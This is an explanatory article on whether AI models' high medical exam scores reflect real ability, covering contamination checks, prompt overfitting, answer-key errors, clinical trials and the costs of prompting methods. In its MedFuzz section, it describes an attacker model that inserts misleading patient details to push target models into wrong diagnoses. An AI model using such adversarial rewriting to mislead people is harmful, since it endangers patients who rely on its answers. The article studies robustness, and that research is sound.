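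| Question set | Overlapping questions | Score with overlap | Score without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 12 of 1,273 (0.9%) | 91.7% | 85.3% |
| MedMCQA | 893 of 4,183 (21.4%) | 75.0% | 70.5% |
| Medical genetics | 48 of 100 (48.0%) | 91.7% | 92.3% |
| College medicine | 47 of 173 (27.2%) | 91.5% | 78.6% |

On MedQA, Med-PaLM 2 answered 11 of the 12 overlapping questions correctly. Even if it had memorized all 11 answers, they would have added less than a percentage point to its score. Reducing the required match to 120 characters raised the overlap to 11.15% of MedQA, or about 142 questions, but the effect on accuracy across the nine sets remained similar.

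The difference was statistically significant only on MedMCQA, where scores were 4.6 points higher on the overlapping questions. Those questions made up about a fifth of the set, so they raised the overall score by only about one point.

A search for exact text misses reworded copies. Singhal and colleagues also could not reliably tell which documents included the correct answer, and they noted that counting only those might have shown a larger effect. They still considered their method better than tests like MELD, which examine only a model's output. But they searched Google's training data, so their results don't show whether OpenAI's contained the questions.

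Fine-tuning gives a specialist model another chance to memorize questions. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), models fine-tuned on medical question sets reproduced 14% to 21% of the answer options that researchers had removed. Learning from practice questions is legitimate, but it can inflate a score if the test contains near-copies of them. Medprompt could have benefited too, since it searches the practice questions for the closest matches. But that search added only 1.1 points to GPT-4's MedQA score, so near-copies probably did not help it much.

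### How much contamination would explain the lead?

GPT-4 with Medprompt beat Med-PaLM 2 by 3.7 points on MedQA. Suppose GPT-4 was really no better than Med-PaLM 2 on unfamiliar questions, scoring 86.5%, but answered every question it had seen correctly. To reach 90.2%, it would have needed to see 27.4% of the test, or about 350 questions:

0.274 × 100 + 0.726 × 86.5 = 90.2

If seeing a question helped only as much as it seemed to help Med-PaLM 2 on MedMCQA, GPT-4 would have needed to see about 80% of the test. Both scenarios are possible, because all of MedQA was available to download. Both assume that Med-PaLM 2 gained nothing from contamination.

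Contamination is a less natural explanation for the gain from prompting. GPT-4 Turbo, the version of GPT-4 used with Medprompt, had the same training data whichever prompt it received, so any memorized answers should have helped with a plain prompt too. Medprompt could still have benefited from contamination if it made memorized answers easier to recall. Testing this requires questions the model cannot have seen.

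### Was the prompt tuned to the test?

Choosing a prompt can overfit a test even without training. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good prompts on about 1,000 questions and keeps the one with the highest score. That score might be a point or so above the average by luck, and the advantage would disappear on new questions.

To guard against this, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft set aside a random 20% of each question set until the end. GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on these "eyes-off" questions and 90.6% on the rest, and it did better on the eyes-off part in six of the nine sets. Overfitting would have tended to produce the opposite pattern.

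The 0.7-point difference does not mean that Medprompt worked better on new questions. The averages give each of the nine sets equal weight, and some sets are very small. Medical genetics has 100 questions, so only 20 were eyes-off. One more correct answer among those 20 would raise that set's score by five points and the overall average by more than half a point. MedQA's eyes-off part had about 255 questions, enough to reveal a large drop but not a drop of one or two points.

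The split also cannot detect contamination. If OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on all of MedQA, the model would have seen the eyes-off questions too, and its scores on the two parts would still have been similar. The split doesn't show whether Medprompt works on a different kind of exam either, because both parts came from the same sources. The similar gains on exams in law, accounting and other subjects are better evidence that it does.

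### An exam held after the model's release

A new exam avoids most of these problems. Medprompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 87.3% to 92.7% on 275 questions from the Japanese medical licensing exam of February 2024. Nori and colleagues called the set JMLE-2024 and included only five-option questions with one correct answer and no images. The models answered in Japanese. The exam's pass mark is usually about 80%.

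OpenAI had released this version of GPT-4 Turbo three months before the exam, so its training data could not have included the questions. Medprompt still raised its score by only slightly less than the 6.3 points it probably added on MedQA. The benefit therefore doesn't seem to depend on recalling leaked answers.

o1-preview, a later OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, scored 98.2% without Medprompt. The exam took place after its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data is supposed to end. This is slightly weaker protection than in GPT-4 Turbo's case, because OpenAI released o1-preview seven months after the exam and outsiders have to rely on the company's stated cutoff.

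GPT-4 Turbo's 92.7% is based on only 275 questions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 89.6% to 95.8%. New exams can also include questions that resemble old ones, so the models may have seen similar cases. The team also ignored the rule that candidates fail automatically if they choose four or more "forbidden" options. Most importantly for the 2023 contest, the paper gives no score for Med-PaLM 2, so the JMLE-2024 results are evidence of GPT-4's ability but not of its lead over Google's model.

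### Adding misleading details

Another approach is to change familiar questions and see whether a model can still answer them. *MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to rewrite MedQA questions to mislead other models or a separate copy of itself. Three of the researchers, including Ness, had also worked on Medprompt.

In each test, one model acts as the attacker and another as the target. If the target answers the original question correctly, the attacker adds patient details that appeal to stereotypes or medical misconceptions but are not supposed to change the correct answer. The attacker has access to that answer and to the target's reasoning and confidence, and uses them to try again if the target still answers correctly. The target has no memory of earlier attempts.

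One question describes a six-year-old boy with jaundice, anemia and severe bone pain. His blood contains clumps of long, curved cells, and the correct diagnosis is sickle cell disease. The attacker added that the boy's family was poor and used herbal remedies. It also added that his parents came from a region where another blood disorder, HbC, was common, and that a sibling had a third disorder. The target then changed its answer to HbC.

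Ness and colleagues used 1,181 MedQA questions. Microsoft Research's *MedFuzz*, a post about the project, gives these scores:

| Target model | Type | Original questions | After one attack | After four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 87.4% | 74.4% | 62.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 87.3% | 77.4% | 66.2% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Medical | 77.9% | 66.4% | 48.4% |
| BioMistral-7B | Medical | 73.1% | 62.0% | 54.4% |
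| GPT-3.5 | General | 64.2% | 48.5% | 33.0% |
| Medllama3-v20 | Medical | 59.0% | 42.7% | 28.8% |
| Meditron-70B | Medical | 47.7% | 29.5% | 13.4% |

The general models lost between 21 and 31 points and the medical models between 19 and 34, so medical training gave no clear protection. The post describes GPT-4 and Claude as still comparable to humans after the attacks, which is generous because the human average it cites is 76.6% on unaltered questions.

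Some of the decline is due to chance. The procedure stops at the first wrong answer, so each additional attempt gives the model another chance to fail a question it only sometimes answers correctly. In the earlier invented example, GPT-4 always answers 80 of every 100 questions correctly and is right 70% of the time on another 12. It would score 88.4% on one attempt. If it had to answer correctly five times in a row, its score would fall to about 82%, even if the added details had no effect. On these assumptions, chance would explain about six of the 25 points that GPT-4 lost.

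Ness and colleagues developed a test for this problem. They replaced the misleading details with harmless ones of the same length and sentence structure, then checked whether the answer changed as much. In one case, they made the boy's parents researchers. They applied the test to only a few attacks on GPT-3.5, and only the sickle cell case passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

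It is also debatable whether a model should ignore all the added details. Ness and colleagues acknowledged that the boy's family history made the wrong diagnoses more likely, although his blood cells still pointed to sickle cell disease. Doctors on the team reviewed only a selection of the altered questions.

MedFuzz measures how easily a model is distracted, and Ness and colleagues said that it does not address contamination. A model could be misled by the distracting details even if it had never seen the question, and one that had memorized the original might recognize it and keep the correct answer.

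### Removing the correct answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". For the man back from Cancun, this would leave lupus, tuberculosis, the syphilis bacterium and "None of the other answers", which would now be correct. A clinician confirmed that the change worked for 68 of the questions. Six models then answered both versions, with a prompt to reason step by step:

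| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The article's text assigns the drops for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o differently, but the counts of correct answers in its results table support the figures above.

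Bedi and colleagues argued that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine has not changed. They took the drops as a sign that models rely on familiar patterns. But the altered version also changes the task, because a model that could once choose the most plausible option while unsure now has to be confident enough to reject all three remaining options. People may find this harder too, but no doctors took the altered test.

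Memorization does not easily explain the differences between the models, either. MedQA was available to all five developers, yet DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length, lost much less accuracy than the others. Perhaps they were better at checking each option before rejecting it. The test had only 68 questions, so the exact size of each drop is uncertain.

A much larger study from Poland supports the view that scores can fall sharply without contamination. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) collected about 38,000 exam questions and altered 68% of them. It replaced some correct answers with "None of the answers is correct", made other questions open-ended, and asked models to identify every correct answer or statement in the rest. The best of 21 models, Qwen3.5-122B, lost 28.4 points in English and 31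 in Polish, although the study found little evidence of contamination.

Some of these changes make a question harder for anyone. A random guess among five options is right 20% of the time, but random guessing earns credit only about 6% of the time when four statements must all be correctly marked true or false. Open-ended answers are also difficult to grade. Lasik and colleagues used another AI model as the judge, and its agreement with medical experts was substantial but far from perfect. In some disputed cases, a model had given a reasonable answer to a different reading of the question.

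### Rebuilding a question from its options

Nananukul and Kejriwal (*From Small to Large*, 2026) tested fourteen recent models for memorization of MedQA and two other exam sets. They showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. Another AI model judged whether the result matched the original. The strongest models succeeded on about one question in four.

They had not necessarily memorized a quarter of the questions, because some options reveal the topic. For example, a model could guess the subject of the earlier MedQA question from the SOD1 option alone, because SOD1 mutations can cause amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. A model might also fail to reconstruct a question it had seen. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore treated the result as indirect evidence of memorization.

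The researchers then compared each model's accuracy on the questions it could and could not reconstruct. Accuracy did not fall sharply on the questions it could not reconstruct, which suggests that the high scores did not depend mainly on memorization.

Removing the answer options had a much larger effect. When the models had to write their own answers, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the two medical models, both versions of MedGemma, dropped the most. Some exam questions make little sense without their options, so part of the decline comes from the change of format. But the models gained a lot from having the correct answer listed, whether or not they had seen the question before.

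## Does a score of 90% mean expert-level medicine?

GPT-4 with Medprompt beat both the 60% pass mark and the 87% "expert" score that researchers usually quote as human benchmarks for MedQA. But the 87% seems to describe strong exam candidates rather than experienced doctors, and it does not come from people answering MedQA. A score of 90% suggests that a model would outscore most candidates on similar questions. It is much weaker evidence about patient care, where studies from 2025 and 2026 found both serious failures and results better than doctors'.

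### Where the "expert" score comes from

Liévin and colleagues compared language models with two human marks, a passing score and an expert score. Their marks for three of the question sets are shown here beside GPT-4's later results:

| Question set | Passing score | Expert score | GPT-4 with Medprompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 60% | 87% | 90.2% |
| MedMCQA | 50% | 90% | 79.1% |
| PubMedQA | – | 78% | 82.0% |

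On MedQA, models passed the lower mark in December 2022 and the higher one less than a year later. The higher mark requires 1,108 correct answers out of 1,273. Med-PaLM 2 fell about seven short in May 2023, and GPT-4 with Medprompt exceeded the mark by 40 in November.

The other two sets show that the label "expert" is not very informative. Codex had already reached 78.2% on PubMedQA in December 2022, just above the expert score, while barely passing MedQA. GPT-4 with Medprompt was still 11 points below the expert score on MedMCQA. Liévin and colleagues took the three expert scores from different sources, so the scores do not represent a single standard.

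The 87% probably comes from the paper that introduced MMLU, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which put the accuracy of USMLE candidates at the 95th percentile at around 87%. Liévin and colleagues used the same figure for MMLU's medical questions and for MedQA. The percentile compares candidates with everyone else taking the exam, mostly medical students and doctors in training, so the "expert" is an excellent student rather than an experienced specialist.

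Hendrycks and colleagues gave no source for the 87%. It is also hard to check, because official USMLE scores are not percentages.

MedQA also seems to be harder than the questions the 87% figure was meant for. In tests by Liévin and colleagues, Codex scored about 70% on MMLU's medical questions and about 56% on MedQA. If MedQA were 13 points harder for people too, a candidate at the 95th percentile would score about 74% on it, and models would have passed that mark in March 2023. This is only a rough estimate, since a question that is hard for a model may be easy for a person, but it suggests that 87% may be too high a mark for a top student.

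Comparisons with real candidates also suggest that GPT-4 would have ranked near the top. It scored about 85% on the German licensing exam, which put it between the 92nd and 99th percentile, according to *Performance of Large Language Models on Cognitive Aptitude Testing*, a paper about a German admission test. In *Reasoning-based LLMs surpass average human performance on medical social skills*, GPT-4 scored 75% on 40 social science questions from UWorld, a popular bank of practice questions, and o1, a later OpenAI model, scored 97.5%. UWorld users averaged 64%, but they were using the questions to learn, so they would probably do better on the day of the exam.

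### Why a pass means less for a model

A licensing exam is only one of the checks on a new doctor. By the time candidates pass all three Steps, their teachers and senior colleagues have watched them interview and examine patients, carry out procedures and respond when someone gets worse. The exam can leave out most of these skills because candidates learn and practice them elsewhere. A pass shows that someone with this training also has the necessary knowledge.

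A model can have medical knowledge without a human graduate's clinical training. Its score measures how well it answers exam questions, and anything else a pass implies about a graduate has to be tested separately.

The exam questions also leave out part of a doctor's work. To diagnose the man back from Cancun, a doctor in a clinic would have to ask about the trip, persuade him to talk about his sex life, and decide to order the urine culture. The exam question gives all of this information and lists the correct cause among its options.

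AI systems also ranked high on medical exams before GPT-4. In August 2017, a specialist system called Med3R officially took the written part of China's medical licensing exam. It scored 456 out of 600, with a pass mark of 360, and beat 96.3% of the human candidates, according to *Master clinical medical knowledge at certificated-doctor-level with deep learning model*. An accuracy of 76% was enough for the top 5% on this exam, but the score needed for that rank varies between exams. Three years later, the best model that Jin and colleagues tested on MedQA's English questions scored 36.7%, so Med3R's high rank on one country's exam had not brought AI much closer to general medical competence.

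### Do models and people find the same questions hard?

When a person scores 90% on an exam, examiners can usually assume that the person missed mostly hard questions and knows the basics. This assumption holds for a model only if the same questions are hard for it.

García-Hidalgo (2026) tested this on Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialty training, which have separate papers for medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The study gave 839 questions to GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and to three sizes of Claude 4.5. Each of these six settings answered every question once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt to act as an expert.

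The best set was correct on 795 questions, or 94.8%. For 828 questions, the study could also calculate the share of human candidates who had answered correctly. It ranked these questions from easiest to hardest twice, once by the human results and once by how many of the 12 sets were correct. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.40, with a 95% range from 0.34 to 0.45, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean unrelated ones.

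The 0.40 correlation should be compared with a figure below 1, because all 12 sets were correct on 668 of the 828 questions. These questions tie for easiest in the models' ranking, even though people found some of them much harder than others. To allow for this, García-Hidalgo simulated the correlation that would result if people and models shared one scale of difficulty and the models were better by the same amount on every question. The result was 0.63, with a range from 0.59 to 0.66. The real figure of 0.40 was clearly lower, so the models had partly different weaknesses from the human candidates.

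*Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?* (2023), an earlier study of 874 questions from the Polish licensing exam, found an even weaker relationship between human scores and model accuracy. The correlations for seven models ranged from 0.20 to 0.29. Each correlation is for a single model, so they are not directly comparable with the Spanish result for 12 sets combined.

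A model that scores 90% may therefore miss something that most students know, and a patient or doctor who relies on the score cannot easily predict what. The models in the Spanish study may still have had real medical knowledge. Always choosing the longest option would have scored only 34.6%, so simple flaws in the questions' wording cannot explain a score of 94.8%. García-Hidalgo also warned that the results neither measure clinical performance nor make the exams less valid for people.

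### How many of MedQA's official answers are wrong?

Another problem with scores above 90% is that some of the questions a model still misses may have no correct answer. Google researchers investigated this while testing Med-Gemini, a family of medical models built on Google's general model Gemini. One version had scored 91.1% on MedQA with the help of web searches. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), they recruited 18 US primary care doctors to recheck all 1,273 test questions, with at least three doctors reviewing each.

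The doctors first saw each question and its four options without the official answer. They chose every option they considered appropriate and noted whether the question referred to something missing, such as a figure or a lab result, that could change their answer. They then saw the official answer and could change their choice. This order kept the official answer from influencing their judgment about missing information, but still let them reconsider before the team counted an answer as an error. They spent a little over four minutes per question on average.

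To combine the judgments, the team repeatedly drew a random committee of three ratings for each question, with the same rating sometimes drawn more than once. It did this 1,000 times and averaged the results. When it required all three ratings to agree, it found these problems:

| Problem | Share of questions | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 3.8% | 48 |
| Probable error in the official answer | 2.9% | 37 |
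| More than one acceptable answer | 0.7% | 9 |

If these judgments are right, even a perfect doctor could not score 100%. Such a doctor would lose 2.9 points by giving the right answer where the official one is wrong, for a score of 97.1%. The score would be lower if the doctor could only guess among four options when information was missing and between two when both were acceptable:

92.6 + 3.8 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 93.9

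The highest score that medical knowledge alone could earn is therefore somewhere between about 94% and 97%.

A model can score higher than that by agreeing with wrong answers, and Med-Gemini seems to have agreed with some. Removing the questions with missing information or probable errors raised its score only from 91.1% to 91.8%. If the two groups did not overlap, they made up 6.7% of the test, and the model's score x on them follows from:

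0.911 = 0.933 × 0.918 + 0.067 × x

This gives x = 0.81, so Med-Gemini matched the official answer on about four out of five questions that the doctors considered faulty. In many cases, the expected answer was probably still easy to recognize without the missing figure. But the model may also have learned what exam writers tend to expect, or have seen some of the questions in training.

Faulty questions do not account for most of Med-Gemini's mistakes. It got about 113 questions wrong, and by this calculation about 97 of those had passed the check. The team also tried a looser rule, under which two ratings out of three were enough to remove a question. This removed up to 20.9% of the test, and Med-Gemini still missed about 7% of the remaining questions.

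Small differences above 90% mean very little, however. Med-Gemini beat GPT-4 with Medprompt by 0.9 points, or about 12 questions, but at least seven times as many questions were doubtful. The ranking of two models this close could depend on which one matched more of the faulty answers.

The recheck has its own weaknesses. Primary care doctors judged questions from many specialties, and the team did not tell them to look anything up. The options that different doctors chose overlapped by only about 50% on average before they saw the official answers, and by about 75% afterwards. Some doctors probably recognized their mistakes, but others may have deferred to an answer that was wrong, in which case the true number of errors is higher than 37. The low initial agreement also suggests that many practicing doctors would score well below 87% on MedQA without preparation, although the team did not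 report their scores.

### Testing whether models use the evidence

In September 2025, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft published *The Illusion of Readiness*, which used stress tests to examine how leading models reach their answers. They gave six models multiple-choice questions that combined a short case description with medical images. Four of the researchers, including Eric Horvitz and Hoifung Poon, had also worked on Medprompt.

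When the researchers removed the images, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*. Many of the *JAMA* questions evidently did not need the image, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can interpret images.

The team next selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone. Many asked only for the diagnosis. Guessing among five options would give 20%, but GPT-5 scored 37.7% without the images. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score without images fell to 20%. The original options must have been helping it, perhaps because it had seen the questions before or had learned which diagnoses usually appear together and which one is usually correct.

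Guessing well is not a fault in itself, since the prompt told the models to reply only with an option and left them no good way to point out that the image was missing. GPT-4o, an older model, often refused to answer anyway and got the lowest score, 3.4%, even though refusing to diagnose from a missing scan would be the right response in a clinic.

In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that matched a different option, so that a previously wrong answer became correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. They took this as a sign that the models often relied on learned associations instead of what the new image showed. They acknowledged that some replacement images may have been harder to interpret. The sample of 40 questions is also small.

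Some of the results favored the models. With the images in place, GPT-5's score rose from 66.3% to 70.9% when the answer options were shuffled. Newer models also did better than older ones under the stricter conditions, which the team described as real but modest progress. Their overall warning was that "medical benchmark scores do not directly reflect real-world readiness." Some of the team had also taken GPT-4 past 90%, which makes the warning a notable qualification of that result. However, these tests used images, and MedQA has none. The closest equivalents for MedQA are the studies that altered its wording or answer options, where scores also fell.

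### Results closer to medical practice

*Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* (2026) criticizes medical tests for treating questions as isolated items when a real case runs from symptoms and tests to treatment and follow-up. Suppose a case requires five decisions and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get the whole case right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). But errors tend to cluster in the same difficult cases, so the actual share would probably be higher, though still below 90%.

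Open-ended diagnosis is also much harder than answering multiple-choice questions. The version of Med-Gemini that scored 91.1% on MedQA also attempted 303 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, for which it had to write its own list of ten possible diagnoses. The correct diagnosis came first in 30.7% of cases and appeared somewhere on the list in 72.3%.

Doctors did even worse on these cases. On the 159 cases in internal medicine, clinicians who could search for information included the correct diagnosis in their lists 47.8% of the time, compared with 74.8% for Med-Gemini with web search. They put it first in 24.5% of cases, compared with 31.4% for Med-Gemini. The model did better on this task, but the journal publishes these cases because they are unusual, and a doctor has already collected and organized the facts.

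Another version of Med-Gemini also did well at some routine writing. In a blind comparison of referral letters, doctors preferred the model's letter in 92% of 25 cases and never preferred the clinician's. For 31 take-home summaries for patients, they preferred the model's version 65% of the time, but more often judged that the clinician's covered everything relevant. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* describes a version trained specially for such tasks, so these results do not show what GPT-4 could have done with a prompt.

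Collecting the facts from a patient is a separate skill, which Tu and colleagues tested in a randomized trial published in *Nature* in 2025. Trained actors played patients in 159 scenarios and held text conversations with either one of 20 primary care doctors or a Google system fine-tuned from PaLM 2, the general model behind Med-PaLM 2. The actors did not know which they were talking to. The system's first diagnosis was correct in 78% of cases, compared with 66% for the doctors. The correct diagnosis was among the system's first three in 90% of cases and among the doctors' first three in 76%.

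This trial is much better evidence of clinical ability than an exam score, because the system had to decide what to ask. But the conditions favored the system, since the doctors were not used to consulting by text chat and could not examine anyone. Actors following a script may also describe their symptoms more clearly than people who are ill. The system was a specialist model, so the trial does not show that a general model with a high MedQA score would do equally well.

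ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026, did much worse in an early test of how well it judged the urgency of medical problems. Clinicians wrote 60 short cases from 21 areas of medicine, and researchers presented each one under 16 different conditions, for 960 responses in all. The product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of true emergencies, according to a summary of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* from the University of Nebraska Medical Center. The emergencies it underestimated included diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

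The 52% is one product's failure rate on written cases at one time, not a rate of harm to real patients. It is still very high for a decision that matters more than most exam questions. An average exam score can hide this weakness because every question has the same weight. On MedQA, a model would lose one point out of 1,273 for sending a patient with ketoacidosis home, the same as for misidentifying the gene that causes a rare disease.

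## Did prompting still matter once models were trained to reason?

Prompting mattered much less on exam questions. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a general model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. With a plain prompt and a single attempt at each question, it scored higher on MedQA than GPT-4 Turbo had with all of Medprompt. Adding solved examples to the prompt lowered o1-preview's score. Voting among several answers still raised it a little, but was expensive. Microsoft's researchers then moved on to a program that manages a whole diagnosis, but most of that system's accuracy also comes from the underlying model.

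### o1-preview without Medprompt

Nori and colleagues, the team behind Medprompt, worked with a co-author from OpenAI and reported that o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA, compared with 90.2% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. The 96.0% appears to include a vote over 15 answers, although their main table labels it zero-shot, which suggests one plain question and one answer. According to Microsoft's summary of the study, o1-preview scored 94.9% with the plain prompt, and the vote added 1.1 points. The 98.2% reported for the Japanese licensing exam probably includes voting too, since o1-preview scored 95.6% there with the plain prompt.

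Even the lower MedQA figure, 94.9%, was a large improvement over GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. It means about 1,208 correct answers, and the number of errors fell by almost half, from 125 to 65. Each question also took one call instead of five.

GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt outscored o1-preview on only one of the nine multiple-choice sets, clinical knowledge, by 95.8% to 93.6%. On MedMCQA, o1-preview scored 83.9% and GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt scored 79.1%. The o1-preview scores also seem to include voting, because Microsoft's chart of the same comparison describes them as ensemble results.

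MedQA left little room for improvement by this point, because its faulty questions limit the score achievable through medical knowledge alone to about 94% to 97%. Nori and colleagues acknowledged that o1-preview might have reached this limit. A small gain from better prompting on MedQA could therefore mean that prompting no longer helps, or that the test can no longer measure the benefit. MedMCQA, where the plain prompt scored 81.4%, left more room for improvement.

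### Medprompt's components, tested again

Nori and colleagues next added parts of Medprompt to o1-preview separately. They ran each test three times and averaged the results, because the model's answers vary between runs. The table shows the score with a plain prompt, then the change in points from each addition:

| Question set | Plain prompt | Five random examples | Five similar examples | Tailored instruction | Vote over 5 | Vote over 15 |
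|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 94.9% | −1.4 | −2.2 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +1.1 |
| MedMCQA | 81.4% | 0.0 | +1.2 | +0.9 | +1.3 | +2.0 |
| MMLU medical subjects | 94.6% | −1.1 | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| Japanese exam | 95.6% | +1.2 | +0.6 | +1.6 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| USMLE sample exam | 94.0% | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.0 | +1.3 | +2.0 |
| USMLE self-assessments | 91.8% | −1.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +1.0 | +1.3 |

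With similar examples in the prompt, o1-preview answered about 28 fewer MedQA questions correctly, although such examples had helped GPT-4 on the same test. They raised o1-preview's scores on MedMCQA and the Japanese exam. Microsoft's summary gives an average loss of half a point, but that figure matches the average of the five sets other than MedMCQA. With MedMCQA included, the average loss is only about 0.2 points, so the examples made little difference overall.

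However, this did not quite test Medprompt's own examples. The printed template for the five-shot prompt has the same plain form as in March 2023, so the examples probably showed only a question and an answer letter, without the explanations that had given Medprompt its largest gain. OpenAI also hid o1-preview's internal reasoning, so the team could not have put it in the prompt, as it had done with GPT-4's.

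The tailored instruction briefly described the task. It said that the questions tested the knowledge and clinical reasoning needed for a medical license, listed subjects such as pathology and pharmacology, and asked the model to think deeply and reply with a letter. With this instruction, the model answered two or three more MedQA questions correctly than with the plain prompt. It also used fewer tokens (the pieces of text that OpenAI charges for), so the instruction added no cost.

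Voting was the only addition that raised the score on all six sets. As in Medprompt, the program shuffled the options before each attempt. Most of the benefit on MedQA came from the first five votes, and another ten added only 0.4 points.

Nori and colleagues also tried to change how long o1-preview reasoned. One prompt described an emergency and asked for the fastest possible answer. The other told the model to take its time and ended with "I will be very sad if you answer quickly and get it wrong." With the second prompt, the model reasoned more and did better on four of five question sets, including MedQA, where it scored 95.1% against 94.3%. It did slightly worse on the MMLU subjects.

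Asking o1-preview to be patient raised its MedQA score by only 0.2 points over the plain prompt and lowered its score on the USMLE sample exam by 0.9 points. Much of the difference between the patient and hurried prompts came from the hurried prompt lowering scores. With the plain prompt, o1-preview already reasoned for about as long as was useful on these questions.

### Why a reasoning model needs fewer examples

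Medprompt's examples had helped GPT-4 mainly by leading it to write out its reasoning. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to do this without examples in the prompt. The model usually attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and the training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Medprompt had to put five successful explanations into the prompt for every question, but a model that has already learned from many successful attempts has little to gain from five more.

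Examples may also hurt performance. If each sample question is followed only by the letter of its answer, the model may copy that pattern and skip the long reasoning that helps it do best. Nori and colleagues suggested that several similar cases might have confused o1-preview. In its guidance, OpenAI warned that too much added material could lower performance and advised against telling the model to think step by step.

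Voting still helped because training can make good reasoning more likely, but o1-preview's answers still varied in quality between attempts.

### What did higher accuracy cost?

Nori and colleagues calculated the cost of answering all 1,273 MedQA questions at the prices of October 2024. Moving from about 88% to 92% and then to 96% multiplied the cost by ten each time, from $5 to $50 to $500. Two further results from Microsoft's cost chart help to put those figures in context:

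| System | Approximate MedQA score | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, five examples | 88% | $5 |
| GPT-4o, Medprompt | 92% | $50 |
| o1-preview, plain prompt | 95% | $100 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Medprompt | 90% | $200 |
| o1-preview, vote over five | 96% | $500 |

With a plain prompt, o1-preview was more accurate than the original Medprompt system and cost about half as much. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview, compared with $30 for GPT-4 Turbo, and charged for the hidden reasoning as well. But Medprompt cost more overall because it sent five long prompts for each question. At about eight cents a question, o1-preview can have produced only about 1,300 tokens per question, or roughly a thousand words, nearly all of them reasoning.

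Medprompt still made sense on a tight budget. It added about 51 correct answers to GPT-4o's total for $45, or about 90 cents each. Five votes with o1-preview added only nine correct answers, or 0.7 points, for about $400, which is around $45 each. That price is hard to justify for exam questions, but a hospital might pay far more to avoid a wrong diagnosis.

### Prompting since o1-preview

Research from 2025 and 2026 gives further reasons to doubt that Medprompt suits current models. Li and colleagues found almost no position bias in models trained to reason at length, so shuffling the answer options has little to correct in them. Including examples in the prompt also lowered scores for ChatGPT 4o and Llama-3.1-8B, which are not reasoning models, so training to reason is not the only reason examples can fail. GPT-4's steady gains from every part of Medprompt may have been typical of only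 a few large models of its time, tested on one kind of question.

All of these studies concern prompts for questions that already contain the relevant facts. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, told Reuters that AI now does extremely well on multiple-choice medical tests but that real consultations are different: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (*Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, The Express Tribune, 2026). King's team had built a system that has to collect the facts itself.

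### A simulated panel of doctors

The system, called the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), is a scaffold, meaning a program that calls a language model many times and decides what to do with the replies. Like Medprompt, it does not change the model's weights. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) described the system and a test for it. Harsha Nori and Eric Horvitz had also led the work on Medprompt.

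The test uses 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. Each begins with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI system being tested can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A separate language model, the "gatekeeper", has the full case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. If someone orders a test that the published case does not mention, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result. The team first let it reply "Not Available", but that gave away which tests were irrelevant.

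Another model, the judge, scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A four or five counts as correct, because the diagnosis would lead to largely the same treatment. The program also adds up the bill, at $300 for each visit plus the price of each test at a large US health system.

In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors with different jobs:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
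- Dr. Test-Chooser selects up to three tests that would best distinguish between them.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests and can veto expensive ones that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the names of the tests are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

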